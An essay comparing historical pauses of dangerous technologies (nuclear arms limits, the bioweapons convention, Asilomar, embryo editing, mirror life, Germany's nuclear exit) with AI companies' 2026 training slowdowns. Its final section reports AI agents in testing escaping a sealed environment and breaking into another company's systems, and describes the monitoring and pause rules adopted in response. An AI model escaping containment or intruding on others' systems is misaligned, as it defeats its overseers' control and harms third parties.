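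The two powers lost little by doing this because extra warheads had become nearly useless. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a country's weapons. With 30,000 warheads, it would have 1,500 left to retaliate with. With 3,700, roughly the current American stockpile, it would have 185, which is still enough to destroy the largest cities of any enemy. The Federation of American Scientists says that no other nuclear-armed state sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads, in a statement reported by The Washington Times (2026).

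Inspection had also become less dangerous. By the 1980s each side had nuclear submarines the other could not reliably find, so showing inspectors a missile base no longer exposed the whole country to a disarming attack. In the INF Treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the kind of on-site inspections Gromyko had resisted.

Neither condition clearly holds for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing strategic benefits, and they think nuclear developments are easier to verify than AI developments. Cutting an arsenal also helps only because a bomb can be stored for decades without doing harm. If the first uncontrollable superintelligence were dangerous as soon as its makers ran it, limiting the number of copies afterwards would be too late.

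### Since New START expired

The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Inspections and data exchanges had ended by 2023, when Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over Western support for Ukraine.

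In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted the offer, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026). His administration wanted a treaty that included China, which experts expect to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Russia replied that Britain and France should then join too, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

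Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. More than seven months later, the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin declared in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026), and Trump said that he and Xi had also agreed on the value of guardrails for AI.

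Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. Gromyko made much the same demand in 1946. A total ban is easy for the side with fewer weapons to propose, since the other side would have to give up more.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), at the Federation of American Scientists, estimate that the world has 12,187 nuclear warheads. Of these, 9,745 are in military stockpiles and the rest await dismantlement. About 3,912 are deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, although SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, puts the figure at 4,012. Around 2,100 are ready for use at short notice.

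The total number of nuclear warheads fell by 144 in a year, while the number available for use rose by 141. The decline now comes only from the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. Hans Kristensen had already warned in the Federation of American Scientists' *SIPRI Yearbook 2025* (2025) that the era of reductions was coming to an end.

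The history of arms control only partly supports the claim that today's leaders cannot bind later ones. Successive American and Soviet or Russian leaders kept major limits in place for decades, even though they could have withdrawn. But the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START lapsed once Washington decided that a deal without China was no longer in its interest. A limit between two rivals can become unattractive when a third catches up, even if both still consider the weapons just as dangerous.

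### The ban on biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first.

In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, American researchers found evidence that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. But generals had little use for biological weapons, which took days to work and depended on the wind, especially when they already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

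The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, also argued that giving up germ weapons was in America's own interest. The weapons could give poor countries a cheap way to kill as many people as an atomic bomb, and American research was helping to show them how. A country with a huge nuclear arsenal had strong reason to discourage this. Renouncing germ weapons also brought political benefits at a time of protests against the use of chemicals in Vietnam.

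Nixon's decision was therefore worth making whatever other countries did, much like the early American ban on CFC sprays. The United States gave up a weapon it believed could work, but it had a more reliable substitute and expected to gain if the weapon disappeared. Later presidents have kept to the decision and have had the same reasons to do so.

Nixon's announcement made an international ban easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, prohibits members from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. It has no inspectors. The Soviets opposed intrusive inspections, and a germ-weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it saw little to lose from a ban it couldn't verify. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet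 Union had a veto. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto for atomic weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

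The weapons' limited usefulness cannot explain this difference in behaviour, because the Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons too. Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were also cheating, and without inspections the Americans had no convincing way to prove otherwise. Genetic engineering was also making new kinds of germ weapon seem possible, and the institutes that promised to build them received money and status. If the Americans really had stopped, a secret programme would put the Soviet Union ahead.

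This record is much worse than the ozone treaty's, where air measurements revealed the illegal CFC-11. Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for some fifteen years, and even a fatal leak did not expose it.

Members of the convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would put its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. Gromyko had also argued in 1946 that inspections would be too intrusive and provide too few guarantees.

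## Moratoriums called by biologists

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume experiments they had voluntarily stopped. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later, on 26 March. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the meeting, whereas states organised the convention.

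Scientists cannot fine or inspect each other, but they depend on one another for grants, jobs, publication and prizes. A shared rule can therefore hold without a law if researchers who break it lose their colleagues' respect. Biologists have used this pressure to restrain work on recombinant DNA, inherited changes to human genes and, most recently, mirror-image organisms, which nobody has yet made.

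### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course Mertz attended, rang Berg to object. Berg saw little danger at first, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

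In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog DNA inside *E. coli*, using a gene that seemed much less likely to do harm. Because of Berg's caution, his own group lost its claim to be first. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg did not know about the experiment until they had finished it, and he was upset about losing the claim.

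By 1974 several groups were planning similar work, so one laboratory's restraint would have achieved little. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter, which conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that waiting would delay worthwhile research.

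#### From a halt to graded rules

The Asilomar meeting ended the moratorium after seven months. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that an overwhelming majority agreed on the last morning that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

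*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of safeguards, based on an experiment's estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including any with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

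The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab.

The feared harms did not appear, and the NIH loosened its rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists a general revision in December 1978 and two further relaxations in 1980. In July 1981 the NIH exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used.

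A longer halt would not have settled the question of safety because, as Fredrickson notes, the suspended experiments were the ones that could answer it. Graded rules let researchers run those experiments while limiting the damage if they were wrong about the risk. This approach suits only a danger that a laboratory can contain.

#### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders mostly knew each other. The NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the later guidelines. The moratorium was also narrow, so researchers could do other experiments during the seven months it lasted.

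Scientists also had selfish reasons to comply. An escaped microbe would probably have infected laboratory staff first, so much of the risk fell on the laboratories themselves. They also wanted to keep politicians out. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted by *Trust in Science*, that researchers had feared a public debate would bring crippling restrictions. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

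Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Yi recounts that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH rules in the race that followed to clone the insulin gene. Most companies chose to follow the guidelines, although these were binding only on researchers with federal funding. Still, the temptation to break the rules was much stronger once there was a product to sell, and the moratorium had ended before then.

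#### The public's part in the decision

Critics objected that the scientists at Asilomar were deciding about risks to everyone without involving the public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the meeting never formally discussed it. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended.

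*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the scientists at the Asilomar meeting reduced a question about what kind of progress people want to one about laboratory accidents. They did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later caused years of conflict over genetically modified crops.

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, preferred guidelines to laws because they were easier to revise as evidence came in. This was an advantage, since the early estimates of risk turned out to be too high. But it also gave people who wanted to do the research a large say in when to relax the rules. They appear to have judged the danger correctly, but that does not make the arrangement safe for a technology whose danger researchers might misjudge.

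Public involvement did not lead to a permanent ban either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium while a board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders studied the risks. The board allowed the work to continue under stricter conditions than the NIH required. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that biotechnology firms came to value local rules because the rules made public opposition more predictable. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of such firms in the world.

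### Heritable gene editing

Editing the DNA of a human embryo changes nearly every cell in the resulting child, who can pass the change on. CRISPR, a cheap way to cut DNA at a chosen point, made this practical in the 2010s. In March 2015 Berg, David Baltimore and others proposed a worldwide moratorium on such editing. In December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

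The Asilomar conference had considered only safety, which experiments could settle. Nobody has specified how to measure societal agreement, or who would declare that the world had reached it. This makes the restriction harder to lift honestly, but it also lets anyone impatient to proceed claim that the condition has already been met or never will be.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but not made them public. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

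Professional disapproval failed to stop He Jiankui, who seems to have expected fame. The reaction probably deterred imitators, although it is hard to separate the effect of his colleagues' anger from that of his prison sentence.

#### Further calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating genetically edited children. They suggested it might last five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it first gave notice, explained its reasons and established that its society broadly agreed.

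Governments did not adopt the proposal. Instead, scientific academies convened an international commission to work out what safe use would require. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) called this premature in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* and argued that a single expert body should not set the agenda for countries with very different values.

In May 2025, three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members mostly treat patients by making genetic changes that are not inherited, so they would give up little under a moratorium, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against their own treatments. Their call was sensible, but it did not require them to sacrifice present income for the sake of the distant future.

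#### Law and business in 2026

About 70 countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos, according to Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, a Lithuanian news report. The United States blocks them through a clause in the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial. Congress first passed the clause in 2015 and has to renew it every year.

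Contrary to the greedy argument, this ban has lasted even though it needs repeated renewal, probably because renewing it was easy. Few members of Congress would have gained anything from edited babies, and any of them could expect blame if one were sick. The regulators who banned strep A vaccine trials were in much the same position.

That may change as companies form around the technology. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a gathering of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, which was meant to connect investors with companies working on human reproduction. Some attendees hoped to make children smarter and stronger as well as healthier. The startup Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, but co-founder Cathy Tie then launched another, Origin Genomics. A third company, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025.

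NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that scientists at Origin's laboratory in New York test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. This is legal because no pregnancy follows, so investors can pay for all the work that comes before a pregnancy. By the time a company asks for permission to start one, it may have a working product and families who want it. Tie told NPR that it may be time to reconsider the ban.

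The safety objection is also getting weaker. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA and can make an embryo lose a whole chromosome. Two recent studies instead used base editing, which changes one letter of the DNA without cutting both strands. Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in either study, told reporters that six years earlier she had seen no future for editing embryos, and that the studies had made treatment conceivable again.

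For now, most families lose little from the prohibition. Couples who carry a serious genetic disease can usually test several embryos and implant one without it, which is a fairly cheap substitute for editing. People who want a child with traits that neither parent can pass on have no comparable substitute, so demand for enhancement would strain the prohibition more.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. No such organism exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years.

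In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to control it. If it also found enough food, it could spread through people, animals and plants, with no obvious way to remove it. The group asked funders to make clear that they would not support attempts to create one.

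The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of these scientists had considered mirror life a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped.

The danger remains theoretical. A mirror bacterium could not use many of the nutrients ordinary bacteria need, although the 38 scientists think some kinds could still thrive. British government science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a report from Kazakhstan. Releasing one to find out would not be safe. Recombinant DNA researchers could start with harmless genes and relax the rules as results came in, whereas the first successful mirror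 organism might already be too dangerous to study.

#### What has happened since the warning

Scientists have mostly accepted the warning about mirror life. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that pretty much everyone agrees. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss what to do.

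Binding measures have been slower to follow. KZ24 reports that *The Economist* has urged countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms, to control orders for unusual biochemical ingredients and to restrict AI systems that could help build such organisms, which implies that countries had not yet agreed on these measures.

A strategy published by RAND in July 2026 explains why efforts to prevent mirror life cannot wait for a near miss. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, there would be few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism was created, and containment might be impossible afterwards. Some people might go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust their own precautions or want a weapon. RAND therefore recommends that the United States start by working openly with China and other scientific powers,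 since an agreement only among allies could provoke the race it was meant to prevent.

The hardest question is where to stop. Mirror molecules can make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. The next step might be a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins. It would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be one of the main parts of a mirror cell. A ban on only the finished cell would still allow a series of profitable steps towards it, as in the greedy argument. An earlier limit would be safer, but it would mean giving up more and would have fewer supporters.

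### How the pauses compare

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit forgone | Small during the moratorium | Small for disease, perhaps large for enhancement | Small, if mirror molecules stay legal |
| Capable actors | A few specialised laboratories | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | None yet |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy in a small, open field | Hard, unless someone talks or tests the child | Few warning signs |
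| Duration so far | Seven months, then graded rules | Since 2015, with one known offender | Since December 2024 |

None of these pauses required anyone to turn down a large, immediate profit, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would. The biologists mostly gave up time, and in some cases a research goal, while a developer that holds back a frontier model gives up income it could start earning within months.

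Short-termism, one part of the greedy argument, cannot explain why scientists gave up mirror cells. They acted at least a decade before they expected the danger to arrive, without an accident to frighten them, and while others remained free to continue. Self-interest might still explain their decision, since a plague that killed everyone would kill its makers too, and they had several other careers open to them.

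Detection matters less when people want recognition, because a biologist gets no credit for a secret discovery. He Jiankui, for example, announced his own violation. Secrecy is more attractive to a clinic with paying customers or a government that wants a weapon. They also care less about what other scientists think of them, so professional norms have the least effect on the groups that are hardest to catch.

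The number of capable actors may matter most for mirror life, because a single success could be enough. Suppose each laboratory that could build a mirror cell has a 1% chance of trying in any year. The chance that none tries for ten years is about 74% with three such laboratories and about 13% with twenty.

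## Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany closed working, profitable nuclear power stations that had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. The biologists who paused their research, by contrast, were not selling what they gave up. Germany's closures followed a series of decisions over 23 years, most of which suited the government of the day. The case is therefore relevant to the assumption that a short-sighted society will always press on with a technology.

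### The steps to closure

Germans were protesting against nuclear power by the early 1970s, when demonstrators stopped a planned plant at Wyhl, near the French border. The Green party grew partly out of this movement. In 1986 the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine contaminated large parts of Germany and strengthened the opposition.

The Greens joined the federal government in 1998 as junior partners of the Social Democrats (SPD), and in 2000 the government agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear power gradually. The two sides signed the deal in June 2001, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026), a Polish news report, and parliament made it law in 2002. The law banned new plants and gave each existing reactor a quota of electricity, worth about 32 years of operation. This pleased Green voters immediately, and the government gave up little, because nobody was planning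 a new reactor and most of the closures would happen under later governments.

In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The companies could sell more electricity from plants they had already paid for, and the government expected billions of euros from a new tax on nuclear fuel.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Merkel suspended the extension three days later, and the next day her government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that her party had governed for nearly six decades, was due to vote on 27 March. Her party lost power there anyway, and the Greens led a German state government for the first time.

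Parliament made the change permanent on 30 June, eight months after it voted for the extension. The plan was to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022 (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, *Nuclear phase-out*, 2025).

Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. That reason is respectable and hard to separate from the electoral one. But her government had judged the same German reactors safe enough the previous autumn, and a safety review that May found them better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had been.

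The closure of the last three reactors is harder to explain by votes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut off most of Germany's gas, polls soon showed that most Germans wanted to keep them. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, argued that the country would have enough electricity without them. The Greens, back in government, accepted a delay of only three and a half months, and the reactors closed on 15 April 2023. A longer extension would have meant a fight between the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the Greens, his coalition partner.

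### Why the costs attracted little attention

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the exit. In *Out of phase*, the economist Olivier Deschenes says one reason is that deaths from coal are less visible than a nuclear accident. Television viewers had watched buildings explode at Fukushima, while coal smoke kills through heart and lung disease, often years later, and death certificates don't name the power station. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, similarly warns that the alarm after Fukushima may have hidden the larger harm from air pollution, which kills about 7 million people a year worldwide.

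Compensation for the power companies also came late. They sued over the 2011 decision, and in 2021, when Merkel was about to leave office, the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

### What replaced the reactors

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. A before-and-after comparison would not have isolated the effect of the closures, because demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power were changing at the same time.

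The economists trained a machine-learning algorithm on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from market conditions such as demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission grid. They then compared a scenario with the actual closures to one in which the reactors kept running. For example, if the closed reactors would have supplied 8 gigawatts in a given hour, the model estimated how much of that each coal or gas plant supplied instead.

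Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output and were still doing so in 2019, even after the economists accounted for faster investment in renewables. Wholesale electricity prices also rose. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, most of it the value they place on the added risk of dying from air pollution. Among about 83 million people, that is €36 to €96 each per year, which few voters would notice.

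In a 2019 working paper, the same economists had estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion a year, and 1,100 added deaths a year. People still quote the 1,100 deaths as if that estimate came with the published cost. The lower published cost does not necessarily mean fewer deaths, because the cost also depends on how much the economists value each life.

Other estimates of the death toll are further apart. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the exit. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, puts the figures at 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they differ mainly in their estimates of how much fossil fuel the reactors would have displaced.

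### The case for closing them

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. The world's reactors have had two accidents as large as Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, eight reactors have a 0.08% chance of one each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, closing them would save an expected €0.4 billion a year, well below even the low estimate of the exit's annual cost, €3 billion.

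Defenders of the exit can fairly reply that two accidents are too few to establish a rate, and that an average hides the risk people fear, of losing a whole region at once. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* notes that neither hospitals nor liability insurance was prepared for Chernobyl or Fukushima. It treats the exit as a question of how much risk people will accept, and reports that 82% of Germans supported it after Fukushima. At the historical rate, an accident would have to cost about €3.75 trillion, close to a year of German economic output, for closing the eight reactors to prevent an average of €3 billion in damage a year. Someone who thinks a meltdown near a large German city could do that much damage, or that the true rate is several times higher, could reasonably favour closing them.

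The faster exit also avoided enough radioactive waste to fill some 500 Castor containers, the heavy casks that hold spent fuel, according to Germany's economics ministry (BMWK, 2021). Germany still has to find a permanent site for the waste it already has.

*German energy transition* makes the defenders' best argument, which is that the exit greatly accelerated German investment in wind and solar power and so helped make both cheaper worldwide. On this view, the exit did not raise emissions.

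Loiacono and colleagues partly support this. They built a "synthetic Germany", an average of other European countries with nuclear power, weighted so that its emissions matched Germany's before the exit. For about six years after the exit began, the real Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the synthetic one. The gap narrowed from 2017 and had disappeared by 2023, which they attribute mainly to stronger growth in renewables. Renuart and Li had earlier used a similar method, but counted all carbon dioxide emissions, and found that the gap was still there when their study period ended in 2019.

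But catching up in 2023 did not help people who had breathed the extra smoke in 2013. Germany would also have burned less coal if it had kept its reactors while building its new wind farms. According to *Newsbrief*, published by the French pro-nuclear group Sauvons le climat, renewables rose from 19% to 46% of German electricity between 2010 and 2022, while nuclear power fell from about 23% to 6%. Well over half of the increase in renewables therefore made up for the loss of another low-carbon source, and fossil fuels fell only from 58% to 46%.

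This comparison assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept the reactors open. Defenders of the exit deny this, and they may be partly right. But renewables' share had already roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010 under an earlier subsidy law, so most of the growth probably did not depend on the decision after Fukushima.

### Other countries kept building

Countries kept building nuclear reactors after Fukushima. DonanımHaber's *Almanya Başbakanından nükleer enerji itirafı*, a Turkish news report from January 2026, cites industry figures of about 70 reactors under construction and 115 more in planning, mostly in Asia. Over the previous twenty years, 102 reactors had started up and 106 had closed. Only Germany and Lithuania have shut all their working plants without active plans to restart or replace them.

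*Green governments* (2020), a study of Baden-Württemberg under its Green-led government, notes that the exit was also easier because Germany could trade electricity with its neighbours. Some of those neighbours, notably France, run reactors, so Germans could stop producing nuclear power without entirely giving up its use. French reactors also didn't threaten Germany in the way that a rival's bomb would. A government that stops unilaterally in a race can neither import the technology it gave up nor count on its rivals' technology being harmless.

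Several governments have since turned back towards nuclear power. In February 2025 Japan, where the accident happened, dropped its goal of depending on reactors as little as possible. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Taiwan closed its last reactor the same month, but has since looked into restarting it. In Spain, where reactors supply about a fifth of the electricity, conservative parties that favour nuclear power won the general election of 29 November 2026. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) predicts that this will end the plan to close the reactors, although energy did not decide the election.

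Germany has not reversed its exit from nuclear power. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since May 2025, called the exit a strategic mistake in January 2026. In March, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, made a similar criticism of countries that had left nuclear power and announced new EU money for it. According to *Merz*, a news report by Estonia's ERR, the chancellor replied that he regretted the exit but could not reverse it. His coalition partner, the SPD, opposes a return, and he refuses to work with the far-right AfD, whose votes he would need instead. The SPD environment minister, Carsten Schneider, argued that a risky technology that still needs state support after 75 years does not deserve more.

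In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and other nuclear experts told the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible and sensible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026).

### When fear pays sooner than gain

In March 2011, a German politician could expect a quicker reward from closing reactors than from keeping them open. The costs came later and fell on people who mostly did not know they were bearing them. This is the short-termism that the greedy argument describes, but here it led to a halt, which shows that immediate fear can stop a technology even if immediate gain can drive one.

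A halt that comes about this way may not be wise. The government closed the reactors to protect lives, but the best available estimates suggest that for years the closures caused more deaths than they prevented. Someone who wants to stop a technology has to consider what people will use instead or go without. For AI, that includes any medical advances a pause would delay.

Germany's record gives mixed support to the third premise, that today's decision-makers cannot bind later ones. The 2002 timetable lasted eight years and the 2010 extension less than one. The 2011 decision has remained in force through four federal elections and a gas crisis, and under a chancellor who regrets it. Coalition politics is part of the reason. Another part is that workers have been dismantling the plants, which makes a restart more expensive each year. Stopping an AI training run destroys nothing comparable,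 so a later government or chief executive could resume it within days.

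## How AI companies slowed their own work in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused part of its most advanced training, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Other developers kept going. According to the greedy argument, a company will take a profitable step if a rival is ready to take it, so these slowdowns test the argument on AI itself. The result depends on what the companies gave up and for how long.

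### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026, it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Anthropic argues in the new version that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The developer in the worked example makes a similar argument at step six, that a rival will go ahead anyway. Anthropic's argument also assumes that its rivals are less careful than it is, which every developer can easily believe about the others.

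Anthropic had finished Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, but delayed it from February until June, when it released a safer version. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches.

In June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, up from less than 10% before early 2025, according to a summary by Fudan University. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also called for a global pause that month, but it promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would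 always refuse. The offer has some value in a trust game, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything until someone can confirm that its rivals have stopped.

### OpenAI pauses twice

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks and had ended by 18 August, when OpenAI described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

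OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. This meant Astra might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety rules, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A week later Anthropic, by contrast, said that it would not need to pause its own models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

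OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and to monitor far more of what its models did. Under the new rules, automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

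OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' estimate that investigating the Hugging Face attack used $4 million to $15 million of computing. The estimate excludes any harm from falling behind competitors. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

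OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra within days.

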